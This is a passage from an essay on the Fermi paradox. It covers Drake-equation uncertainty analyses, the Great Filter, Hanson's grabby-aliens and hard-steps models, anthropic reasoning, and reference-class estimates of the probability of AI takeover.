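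| fp, fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne, habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl, fraction of those on which life appears | from a separate model |
| fi, fraction of those on which intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc, fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| L, years for which they remain detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

Within each range, every order of magnitude is equally probable. For the origin of life they use the formula

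fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

Here λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time, *V* is the volume of suitable chemicals on a planet, and *t* is the time available. The time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, because the necessary reactions might happen throughout an ocean or only in thin films near a source of heat. The rate is the least certain. If life had to begin with a long molecule that came together by chance, the rate would fall exponentially with the molecule's length. There are about 10³⁰ possible RNA strands of 50 units and about 10⁹⁰ of 150 units, so even modest uncertainty about the length makes the rate extremely uncertain.

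"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" represents this uncertainty by giving λVt, the expected number of times life starts on a habitable planet, a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The resulting distribution for *N* has a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32, with a 52% chance that *N* is below 1 and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

Most of this comes from uncertainty about the origin of life. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature still leaves a 41% chance of being alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance of being alone in the observable universe. If instead life appeared on every habitable planet, the other ranges in the table would leave roughly a 10% chance of being alone in the galaxy and no chance of being alone in the universe. The median matters much less than the spread, since raising the median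 by ten orders of magnitude changes these probabilities by at most eight percentage points.

The distribution also gives a probability of about 42% to life appearing on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion, but only about 2% to life appearing on between 1% and 99% of them. Under this distribution, life is likely to be either very rare or nearly universal on habitable planets. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. The time chemistry takes to produce life doesn't depend on how long a planet lasts, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar.

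### What the silence adds

So far the calculation leaves out the fact that we have seen nobody. To include it, Bayes' rule requires the probability of seeing nobody for each possible value of *N*. If we could detect every civilisation within a distance *d*, and there were on average ρ civilisations per unit of volume, that probability would be

P(none within d) = e^(−4πρd³/3)

(The preprint prints one minus this expression, apparently by mistake.) Sandberg and colleagues made separate calculations for four observations:

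| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median fl | Median L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None taken into account | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 years |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 years |
| None within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 years |
| No galaxy taken over in the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 years |
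| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1,000,000 years |

Listening to nearby stars makes little difference. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) reach a similar view of radio searches using a different model, which simulates life on nearby planets as it advances or goes extinct. They count only signals that would have reached us in the roughly 65 years that we have been able to detect them. Even with many habitable planets, the median probability of contact is below 42%. It is below 6% if life usually takes as long as it did on Earth to develop the necessary technology.

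The median for *fl* falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median for *L* falls by a factor of about two at most. When a product is smaller than expected, our estimates of its most uncertain factors fall the most, and the origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor here. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step is probably in our past, and that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

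The fall by a factor of 10³⁷ is less impressive than it looks. An observation that only ruled out values of *fl* above one in a million would already leave a median of about 10⁻³⁸. We can infer from the silence that *fl* is low (if civilisations spread), but the rest of the drop comes from the shape of the prior.

A more serious problem with the figures for *L* is that *L* cancels out of the settlement calculation as printed. The calculation uses *N* divided by *L*, the rate at which civilisations appear, so its median could not have moved. The formula also assumes that civilisations settle the galaxy, but one that died within Garrett's 100 to 200 years would settle nothing. For the Ĝ survey, the authors assume a fixed 1% chance that a civilisation takes over its galaxy, if this is possible at all. Neither calculation allows the silence to change our estimate of how many civilisations survive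 long enough to spread, which is the subject of Hanson's argument. The authors do say that settlement is awkward to fit into the Drake equation, and they give other models in a supplement.

A more direct argument also supports their conclusion. On their prior, there is about a 44% chance that life is too rare for another civilisation ever to have appeared in the galaxy. The chance of an unsettled galaxy is therefore at least about 44%, even if every civilisation that appears survives and spreads. If no civilisation survives, that chance is at most 100%. The likelihood ratio in favour of a filter ahead of us is therefore no more than about 2.3. Someone who gave such a filter a probability of 10% before considering that the galaxy appears unsettled should raise it to at most about 20%.

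This increase is moderate, and it depends on that 44%. If we were nearly sure that life is common, an unsettled galaxy would be very improbable unless something stopped civilisations from spreading, and the likelihood ratio could be enormous. Sandberg and colleagues accept a version of this, saying that their conclusion can fail if the uncertainty about past steps is less than about seven orders of magnitude, which is close to the eight they allow for *L*.

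It can also fail if *fc*, the fraction of civilisations that become detectable, is radically uncertain. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) suggests that we understand so little about the detectability of alien technology that the Fermi paradox may not need a solution. If so, the silence is weaker evidence that life is rare, but it doesn't become evidence that civilisations die, since they may be hard to see. Sandberg and colleagues allow for the possibility that we would systematically fail to notice other civilisations. The more likely we think this is, the closer the probability that we are alone in the galaxy stays to the original 52%.

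Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, calls *L* the most important factor in practice because it limits how far a civilisation's influence can reach. This is compatible with Sandberg's result, since how long civilisations last may largely determine whether they ever meet, even if we can learn little about their lifespans from an empty sky.

A rare origin of life also has an advantage over explanations in which civilisations destroy themselves, because any chemical obstacle to life starting would apply on every planet. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would still leave most of the paradox in place. Ćirković makes the related objection that universal self-destruction requires many independent causes to produce the same result every time.

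### Objections to the prior

In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* (2020), James Fodor objects that the result depends on the unusual treatment of *fl*, and that multiplying many numbers that cannot exceed 1 favours an empty galaxy. For example, if there are several possible genetic systems, life should have more ways to begin, but Sandberg and colleagues count this as a further source of uncertainty. Since *fl* cannot exceed 1 but can fall almost without limit, the extra uncertainty makes life seem rarer. Fodor also looked up some of the lowest published estimates that Sandberg and colleagues had used, and he found that four of the six he could check had been misreported.

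He then reran the model with *fl* between 0.01 and 1 and changed the ranges for the other factors, for example allowing up to 100 habitable planets and moons per star instead of at most one. Together, these changes reduced the chance of being alone in the galaxy to 6%, and the chance of being alone in the observable universe to practically zero. In another version, he kept Sandberg's ranges for the other factors and took the range for *fl* from published estimates. The chance of being alone was still 50% for the galaxy, but only 0.004% for the universe. The model can therefore produce a substantial chance of an empty galaxy, but not of an empty universe, without the 50 orders of magnitude of uncertainty in *fl*.

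One reply to Fodor was that multiplying probabilities is not biased. This seems right, since life needs every step to succeed, and Prantzos also notes that the biological factors have an upper limit but no known lower one. The objection about genetic systems is better, because a new route to life should raise the median as well as widen the spread. But with a spread this large, even a big increase in the median makes little difference, so the objection does not restore the paradox unless someone also shows that the spread is much too wide.

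Fodor's preferred range for *fl* relies on a 2002 study by Lineweaver and Davis, who inferred from life's early appearance on Earth that it arises on at least 13% of similar planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) criticises their uniform prior between 0 and 1 as overconfident. Before any evidence is considered, that prior gives only a 0.1% probability to life appearing on fewer than one planet in a thousand. Lacki, in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), uses a prior that spreads probability over many more orders of magnitude, and obtains only a 15% probability that life has arisen on any other planet in the universe. *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (2018) describes the form of the prior as completely unknown.

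Life's early start on Earth could narrow the prior if we knew how to interpret it. Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) describes a study that dates the last common ancestor of all living things to about 4.2 billion years ago and concludes that it already lived among other microbes. This suggests that life starts easily. But evolution then took about four billion years to produce intelligent observers, and Earth will be habitable for only five or six billion years in total. If evolution usually takes that long, observers will find that life started early on their planet even if life hardly ever starts at all.

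Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, allows for this selection effect. He finds odds of at least 3 to 1 in favour of a rapid origin if he uses the oldest microfossils, 9 to 1 if he uses carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago, and about 13 to 1 if life's common ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago. A likelihood ratio of 13 would cut the chance of being alone in the galaxy from 52% to about 16% under Sandberg's prior. It would also raise the largest possible likelihood ratio for a filter ahead from 2.3 to about 16, enough to raise someone's probability of a filter ahead from 10% to 64%.

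But Kipping's result applies to planets like the early Earth, and he warns that these may be rare. Sandberg and colleagues count almost any rocky planet at the right distance from its star as habitable. If life also needs some unusual feature of the early Earth, it could have begun quickly here and still be extremely rare. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) likewise conclude in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that life's early start on Earth does not rule out the view that life is rare.

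Some people think that our existence is evidence that life is common. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* argues that Earth was a typical lifeless planet before life began, so we should count what happened next as we would the outcome of any other trial. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion reached a similar conclusion from a different argument, that we should favour hypotheses on which there are more observers like us, and that this makes a filter ahead much more likely.

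Brewer and colleagues explain why the second argument may go wrong. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. The more Welsh people there are, the more likely it is that one of them is Alice. But the more people there are altogether, the less likely it is that a person picked at random from both countries is Alice. The probability of both is proportional to

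(number of Welsh people) / (number of people in both countries)

Her birth is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of the total, but not that the total is large. By the same reasoning, our existence is not by itself evidence that the universe is crowded. Whether this reasoning is correct is far from settled, and Sandberg's result depends on it. If Earth counted as an ordinary trial, its one success would rule out nearly all of the low values of *fl* that make an empty universe plausible.

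### Why life on Mars might be bad news

A second, independent origin of life would avoid this difficulty, because our existence doesn't depend on it. Suppose astronomers found one on Mars, and Mars was a fair sample of habitable planets. On Sandberg and colleagues' prior, the probability that life appears on fewer than 1% of such planets would fall from 48% to less than 0.01%. Their other ranges would then imply at least a thousand civilisations over the galaxy's history, and typically tens of millions. We would need to explain why none of them had settled the galaxy.

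The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore hopes that we find no life beyond Earth. In a 2008 essay, he applied Hanson's argument to Mars and concluded that a sterile Mars would be good news, because life there would rule out the origin of life as the Great Filter. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) adds that a discovery would be worse news the closer the organisms were to our own stage, because each further step they had taken would also be ruled out as the filter.

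Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this argument with Bayes' rule. They use three probabilities: *r*, that a suitable planet develops simple life; *s*, that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours; and *q*, that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. With around 10²² suitable planets and no visible civilisation, the product *rsq* must be tiny. If the three are independent, finding simple life raises the estimate of *r* and lowers the expected value of *q*, as Bostrom says. This holds for both a uniform prior and one that gives equal weight to each order of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

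The result reverses if the three probabilities rise and fall together. This could happen if some universes have laws that favour complexity at every level and others have laws that hinder it. If *r*, *s* and *q* are always equal, finding simple life raises the expected value of all three, so the discovery is good news. Verendel and Häggström consider this prior too extreme, but they show that the result still reverses when the prior gives unequal values a small probability.

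The good news would be very limited. If the universe has 10²² planets and is empty, the common value must be below roughly 5 × 10⁻⁸. The discovery would raise the expected *q* about a hundredfold, but only to around 2 × 10⁻⁸. It is also hard to see why the chemistry of the first cells would be strong evidence about whether a technical civilisation survives. A link between *r* and *s* is more plausible, since both depend on biology.

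Sandberg and colleagues respond to the point about correlation in a footnote. They considered whether neighbouring planets might share the same fate because life travels between them or because gamma-ray bursts sterilise whole regions, and found a modest effect. This does not answer Verendel and Häggström, who are concerned with what we can learn from one step about the next.

Bostrom's conclusion would also be too strong if intelligence were much rarer than the one in a thousand that Sandberg's range allows. Finding microbes on Mars would not rule this out. They might not even have originated separately from life on Earth, because meteorites can carry material between the two planets. Organisms with a different genetic chemistry would be stronger evidence of a separate origin.

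Signs of life on a planet around another star, such as oxygen or chlorophyll, would largely avoid the problem of shared ancestry, if astronomers could rule out a non-biological source. Finding none would be less informative. If 100 habitable planets all proved lifeless, *fl* would probably be below about 3%, but it could still be one in a thousand or 10⁻⁵⁰. Chemists may be able to raise the lower bound by finding out how short a molecule can be and still copy itself.

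## A model of expanding civilisations that commits itself to numbers

An empty sky has many possible explanations, and we can't choose between them from that observation alone. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, narrow the question to civilisations that would be hard to miss. They call a civilisation loud, or "grabby", if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies, and quiet otherwise. Their model of loud civilisations has three adjustable numbers, which they estimate from the history of life on Earth, the present age of the universe and the absence of anything artificial in the sky. From these they calculate how much of space loud civilisations already occupy and when we would meet one.

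### Why humanity seems early

About 95% of stars last longer than the sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. If life can arise on planets around these small, long-lived stars, most of the time available for it lies in the future, and we have appeared early. How early depends on how quickly a planet's chance of producing a civilisation grows as the planet ages.

Hanson and colleagues take their answer from the physicist Brandon Carter, who noticed in 1983 that humans had appeared about halfway through the sun's life of ten billion years. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning before criticising it. Evolution has no obvious connection to how long stars burn, so it would be a coincidence if observers typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If they typically took much less time,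 Carter thought, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that they typically take much longer. On nearly every planet, the star would then die before observers evolved. The rare planets that did produce observers would have to do so before their star died, and would often do so late in its life.

Carter attributed the delay to hard steps. A hard step is one that evolution must take to produce beings like us, and that would on average take much longer than the time available. If a step takes *a* years on average, and *t* is much shorter than *a*, the chance that it happens within *t* years is about *t*/*a*. With two steps in sequence, the first can happen at any moment *s*, which leaves *t* − *s* for the second. Adding up over all these moments gives

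∫₀ᵗ (1/a₁) × (t − s)/a₂ ds = t²/(2a₁a₂)

Each further step adds another factor of *t*, so for *n* steps

P(t) ≈ tⁿ/(n! a₁a₂…aₙ)

The difficulty of the steps affects how probable success is, but not how the probability grows with time. It always grows as *tⁿ*.

If a civilisation requires six hard steps, the chance that one has appeared on a planet grows with the sixth power of the time since the planet became habitable. Doubling that time from five billion to ten billion years multiplies the chance by 2⁶, or 64. So only one in 64 of the civilisations that appear on such planets within ten billion years appears in the first five billion, compared with half if there is only one hard step. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years has a million times the chance of one that stays habitable for five billion.

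Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell usually needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, each of them unlikely within a lifetime, and the ages at which people develop cancer have confirmed the power law. The formula is therefore sound where its assumptions hold, but the cancer data don't show whether evolution satisfies them.

The power law makes us look early when it is applied to the whole universe. With six hard steps, at most 10.6% of civilisations would have appeared by now even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years, and under 1% if some planets lasted for over a trillion years. The paper's abstract puts the share of advanced life still to come at over 99% unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets last less than 50 billion years, but the calculations for short-lived planets do not support so high a figure.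 Being in the first tenth would be a mild coincidence, so our earliness is a serious puzzle only if long-lived planets can host life.

### How loud civilisations set a deadline

Hanson and colleagues reply that most of those later civilisations will never exist. Once a loud civilisation has taken over a region, no independent civilisation can arise there and see an empty sky. If loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, civilisations like ours must all appear before that happens, so our date is no longer unusual.

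Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the Earth's history. When a planet completes all its hard steps in time, the steps and the time left over at the end have the same average length, however difficult each step was. This is why the 100-hour lock in Hanson's earlier example took no longer than the 10-hour one. The Earth has about 5.4 billion habitable years, so with *n* hard steps each interval should last about 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years. Roughly 1.1 billion years remain for complex life, which gives *n* = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives *n* = 12.5. Hanson and colleagues adopt six as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. Carter at first allowed only one or two steps, because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for another five billion years, but he later raised the count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*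 (2007).

The estimate of 12.5 is valid only if the origin of life was a hard step. If life starts quickly on planets like the early Earth, as Kipping found, those 0.4 billion years can't be used to estimate the number of hard steps, and only the estimate of 3.9 remains. Doubling the time would then multiply the chance by about 15 instead of 64.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the rate at which loud civilisations appear from our own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming loud within ten million years, and that our date is a typical one for such a civilisation to begin. They argue that the date is informative even if we never expand, just as someone on a strange planet who feels able to jump 1.3 metres can judge its gravity without jumping. If there are three or more steps, our date fixes the rate to within about a factor of two.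 But it is a single data point, and because it is an input to the model, it can't also count as a successful prediction.

The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. If a civilisation starts *D* light years away and expands at a fraction *s* of the speed of light, its light reaches us after *D* years and the civilisation itself after *D*/*s* years. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we could watch it coming for

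D(1/s − 1) years

If a civilisation starts a billion light years away and expands at a tenth of the speed of light, its light reaches us nine billion years before it does. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the gap is only about 110 million years. Most newcomers would therefore be able to see slow civilisations, usually as regions much larger than the full moon. Fast ones would arrive soon after their light, so few observers would live at a time when they could see one. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues conclude that loud civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

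Even expansion at half the speed of light fits poorly with our seeing no loud civilisations. In the paper's example with six steps and that speed, more than three quarters of new loud civilisations can already see another one when they begin, which would put us in the minority that cannot.

### The predictions

Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to two billion years, which is too far off for anyone alive today to check. The model's consequences for quiet civilisations are more immediate, because they bear on current searches and on our own prospects.

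If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, there must be some average number of quiet civilisations for each loud one. The paper calls this ratio *R*, so a quiet civilisation has a chance of 1/*R* of becoming loud. With six steps and expansion near the speed of light, these are the ratios at which we should expect one quiet civilisation:

| Where the quiet civilisation would be | Quiet civilisations needed per loud one |
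|---|---|
| Anywhere in the universe, with its light reaching us now | over 1,000 |
| In our galaxy, at any time so far | over 10,000 |
| In our galaxy, active now | over 10 million |

The figures for active civilisations are based on each lasting a million years, and shorter lifetimes require a higher ratio of quiet civilisations to loud ones. If they last only 200 years, as Garrett suggests, the ratio would have to be about 50 billion to one for us to expect a single neighbour in the galaxy today.

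People who hope for a radio signal must therefore accept a low estimate of humanity's chance of spreading through space. A ratio of 10,000 would put that chance at one in 10,000. When one of the paper's authors asked his Twitter followers about humanity's chance, the median answer implied a ratio of about 2.5, which would make it very unlikely that our galaxy has ever held another civilisation. A high ratio does not necessarily mean that civilisations die out, since some may survive and choose not to expand.

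### What would count against the model

Seeing a large region of altered galaxies would refute the claim that expansion is too fast to see, but it would confirm that loud civilisations exist. Hanson and colleagues also consider that such regions might look only slightly different from the rest of space, so that we have overlooked them. Expansion could then be slower, and astronomers should find long circular arcs at the regions' edges. This alternative meets Popper's condition for legitimately rescuing a theory, because it leads to a new prediction. However, a search that found no arcs would not count against the fast version of the model, and neither do the surveys that found no waste heat from galaxy-wide civilisations.

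Ivliev objects that the model assumes visible expansion, which his quiet probes would not produce. Such probes would fit the model only if they stopped new civilisations from arising. If they lay dormant and left planets alone, they would set no deadline for civilisations to arise, and our early arrival would still need an explanation.

The assumption of hard steps is easier to test. Its supporters usually point to five events that seem to have happened only once: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of two or three at most, much as the model predicts. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model if supporters chose the events partly for their spacing. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, the Earth scientist Andrew Watson requires candidates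 to be both unique and well spaced.

Mills and colleagues doubt that unique events must be improbable. A step may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago. An amoeba, *Paulinella*, independently did much the same thing about 100 million years ago, though biologists long thought such an event had happened only once. We know of only three such species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have learned of them. Alternatively, the first organisms to take a step may have prevented others from repeating it. Life filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which it had begun.

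Carter found it hard to think of any reason why humans should have been "greatly delayed" if evolution was quick. Mills and colleagues suggest that a lack of oxygen delayed us. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the Earth's history. If we count from then, humans appeared in roughly the first third of a period that should last another billion years, so we no longer look late.

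If only the environment held evolution back, suitable planets would produce civilisations at a fairly predictable time, a few billion years after forming. The power law would no longer apply, and most of the earliness puzzle would disappear. But Fermi's question would become harder to answer, since most Earth-like planets are older than ours. Mills and colleagues leave open the possibility that the Earth gained its oxygen unusually fast, which could explain why older planets haven't produced civilisations, but nobody knows whether it was fast or slow.

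They say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model. Ćirković reported falling confidence in Carter's argument as early as 2009, but *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) still presents the hard-steps model and the environmental account as alternatives. A mixture of the two is also possible. Hanson and colleagues allow for fixed delays, which shorten the time available for the hard steps and so lower the estimate of *n*. A long wait for oxygen could leave only one or two hard steps, too few to make us look very early unless planets last a long time.

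Telescopes may help to decide whether the early steps were hard. If they were, few Earth-like planets should have oxygen in their atmospheres. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen should be common, and its level should depend mainly on a planet's age. Finding oxygen on many planets would remove life and photosynthesis from the list of hard steps, although complex cells, animals and human intelligence could still be hard.

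The earliness puzzle would also shrink if small stars were unsuitable for life. Their planets may always keep the same side facing the star, suffer violent flares or lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that these long-lived stars are so numerous, and the power law favours them so strongly, that this explanation works only if we rule them out almost completely. They also argue that many of these problems would hardly matter on planets covered by ocean.

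Our own star is some evidence against small stars as homes for civilisations. According to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), if the hard-steps model is right, we would be unlikely to orbit a yellow star unless planets that always show their star the same face are uninhabitable. The deadline weakens this argument by removing the far future from the comparison, but the small stars that already exist still count. If every star were equally suitable, only about one civilisation in twenty would orbit a star as short-lived as the sun. But our yellow sun would be nearly as well explained if small stars were much less suitable as if they were completely unsuitable, and the puzzle would then remain.

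### Reasoning from our own existence

Hanson and colleagues treat humanity as a typical member of a group, and their results depend on how we do this. There are two main rules:

- **The self-sampling assumption** tells us to reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers of our kind who actually exist.
- **The self-indication assumption** tells us to reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses on which there are more observers like us.

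Two hypotheses could start out equally probable, one that a single civilisation ever reaches our stage and the other that a thousand do. If we compare ourselves only with civilisations at our stage, self-sampling leaves the odds even, because we are typical under both hypotheses. Self-indication makes the odds a thousand to one in favour of the second. Astronomers cannot test which rule to use, because two people can agree on every observation and still apply different rules.

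Hanson and colleagues treat our date as a random draw from the dates at which loud civilisations begin, which is in effect self-sampling. They acknowledge that self-indication would favour high values of *R* in proportion to *R*. Under self-indication, a person who first gave a 99% probability to a ratio of 2.5 and 1% to a ratio of 10,000 would become about 98% confident in the higher one without any new observation. If the higher ratio is correct, humanity's chance of expanding is one in 10,000 rather than 40%.

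Katja Grace had drawn the general conclusion in 2010, arguing in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* that most of the Great Filter probably lies in our future, even if the steps behind us look about as hard as those to come. Suppose that one planet in a billion produces a civilisation that fills space. If the filter is early, perhaps one planet in a billion reaches our stage and all of those civilisations expand. If it is late, perhaps one planet in ten reaches our stage and only one in 100 million of those civilisations expands. The sky looks equally empty in both cases. But a late filter leaves 100 million times as many civilisations at our stage, so self-indication multiplies its odds by 100 million, which would raise a probability of one in a million to 99%.

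Hanson had favoured self-indication and suggested that it helped to explain why time has a direction. In *Very Bad News*, he reported with regret that, given a Great Filter, "self-indication implies doom".

Some of the worry remains even if we reject self-indication. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compared three rules, at most one of which can be correct, and found that all three could raise the estimated risk of human extinction, though for self-sampling this depended on the numbers she put in. Self-sampling leads to something like the older Doomsday Argument, as she explains in *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument*. If humanity had a vast future, we would be among the first people ever to live, which would be surprising if we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives.

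Her argument also bears on the finding by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord that we can infer little about our future from the silence, because life may be extremely rare. Self-indication gives very little weight to that possibility, since a universe in which life hardly ever starts contains hardly anyone like us. The physicist S. Jay Olson, whose models of expanding civilisations Hanson and colleagues simplified, extended the analysis to what we should expect to see in other galaxies. He wrote *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) after Ord asked him how self-indication would change Olson's earlier conclusions.

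Other critics dispute how these arguments count observers. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports that Whitmire rejects Carter's use of selection effects and, like *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, counts the Earth as an ordinary trial for the origin of life. A single trial, however, can support only a limited conclusion. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, uses anthropic reasoning against Hanson's model. One could argue, for example, that if loud civilisations hold nearly half of space and are densely populated, most observers belong to one, so it is odd that we do not. Hanson and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing us only with civilisations at the moment they begin, but they need a reason for excluding all other observers.

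*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* accepts self-indication for the sake of argument but disputes the doomsday conclusion drawn from it. Civilisations that survived long enough to run detailed simulations of their past could create far more observers with our experiences than evolution did. Self-indication would then favour a universe in which some civilisations survive, and we would probably be living in one of their simulations. The empty sky might be part of the simulation, in which case it would be weak evidence of how often real civilisations die.

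## Two ways to put a number on AI takeover

The lack of visible alien civilizations is weak evidence about what AI will do on Earth, so people who want a probability for AI takeover need another way to estimate it. They use "takeover" to mean that AI systems end up controlling the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone survives. One method is to count how often similar things have happened. The other is to divide the takeover into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities.

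### Counting past cases

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for the probability of something that has not happened in *n* trials. Suppose that each of *n* earlier technologies had the same unknown probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that ended human control, and that before looking at the record we thought every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. If none of them caused one, the probability for the next technology is

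∫₀¹ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

because the first integral equals 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) and the second equals 1/(n + 1).

Someone who compares AI with 20 earlier technologies gets 1/22, or about 4.5%, while someone who compares it with 1,000 gets 0.1%. The shorter list might contain only technologies that changed whole societies, such as farming, writing, steam power and nuclear weapons. The longer one has to include harmless things like the bicycle and the refrigerator, which nobody expected to end human control, and these lower the estimate. The choice of prior matters much less. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, roughly halves the estimates to 2.4% and 0.05%, while using the longer list divides the estimate by 45. A person who thinks that nothing in history resembles superintelligence has *n* = 0 and gets 50%, the average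 of the prior.

Counting time instead of technologies has the same weakness. A commenter on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon because any one decade, out of all possible decades, is very unlikely to be the one when it arrives. If we start counting in 1956, the year of the first AI conference, seven decades have passed without superintelligence, and Laplace's rule gives a 1/9 chance, or 11%, for the next. If we start with the origin of our species, about 20,000 decades have passed and the chance is 0.005%. But the second count treats every decade as a failed attempt, and most of them were in the Stone Age, when nobody was trying to build a superintelligence.

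### Rival reference classes

One alternative is to count years of human survival. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be

(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ e^(−14.3)

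which is less than one in a million. The true rate is therefore almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving would be about 10%, so the rate is probably below that too. Over a century these two rates come to about 0.7% and 0.1%.

Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues limit their bound of less than 1% per century to extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. They warn that it offers no guarantee against dangers our ancestors did not face, so it does not show that AI has less than a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. Ord has separately put the risk from AI at about 10% over the next century.

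The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog notes that many people have predicted human extinction and all of them were wrong. He considers this some reason to doubt the latest prediction, but not a decisive one, since the present really is different. The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction (an observation selection effect). Predictions of smaller disasters, such as mass famine, avoid this problem because survivors would have recorded the correct ones. The record also groups prophets who had no evidence with scientists who had some, and people disagree about which group AI researchers resemble.

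The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy chooses cases in which the weaker side lost. Movich reports in a post that Yampolskiy compares AI's advantage over humans to that of colonial armies, describing it as "guns against sticks". Movich accepts that the comparison captures the difference in power but thinks it misidentifies the source of the danger, because superior technology did not drive conquest.

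Other people estimate the risk from what happened when a more capable species met less capable ones, and their answer also depends on which encounters they count. At least four other kinds of human were alive when ours began to spread across the world, and all four are now extinct. If all *n* past cases ended badly, Laplace's rule puts the probability that the next one will too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 83% for four cases. But humans have also lived alongside about 6,000 other mammal species, and fewer than 100 of them (less than 2%) have died out since 1500. In neither count did the less capable species design the more capable one or have a chance to test it beforehand.

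Kahneman called reasoning from past cases, as in Fox's survey of textbook teams, the outside view. The inside view is reasoning from the details of one's own case. In a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people had stretched "outside view" to cover many other things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Psychologists have evidence that reference classes improve forecasts, and Kokotajlo objected to people claiming the same authority for less well-tested methods. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method instead. That would help here, because someone who says AI takeover is unlikely on the outside view might be thinking of 20 technologies, 20,000 decades or a general dislike of strange ideas.

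### Whether any class is good enough

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that no suitable reference class exists for estimating the risk of extinction caused by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the answer by 20%. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes for AI extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the two main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

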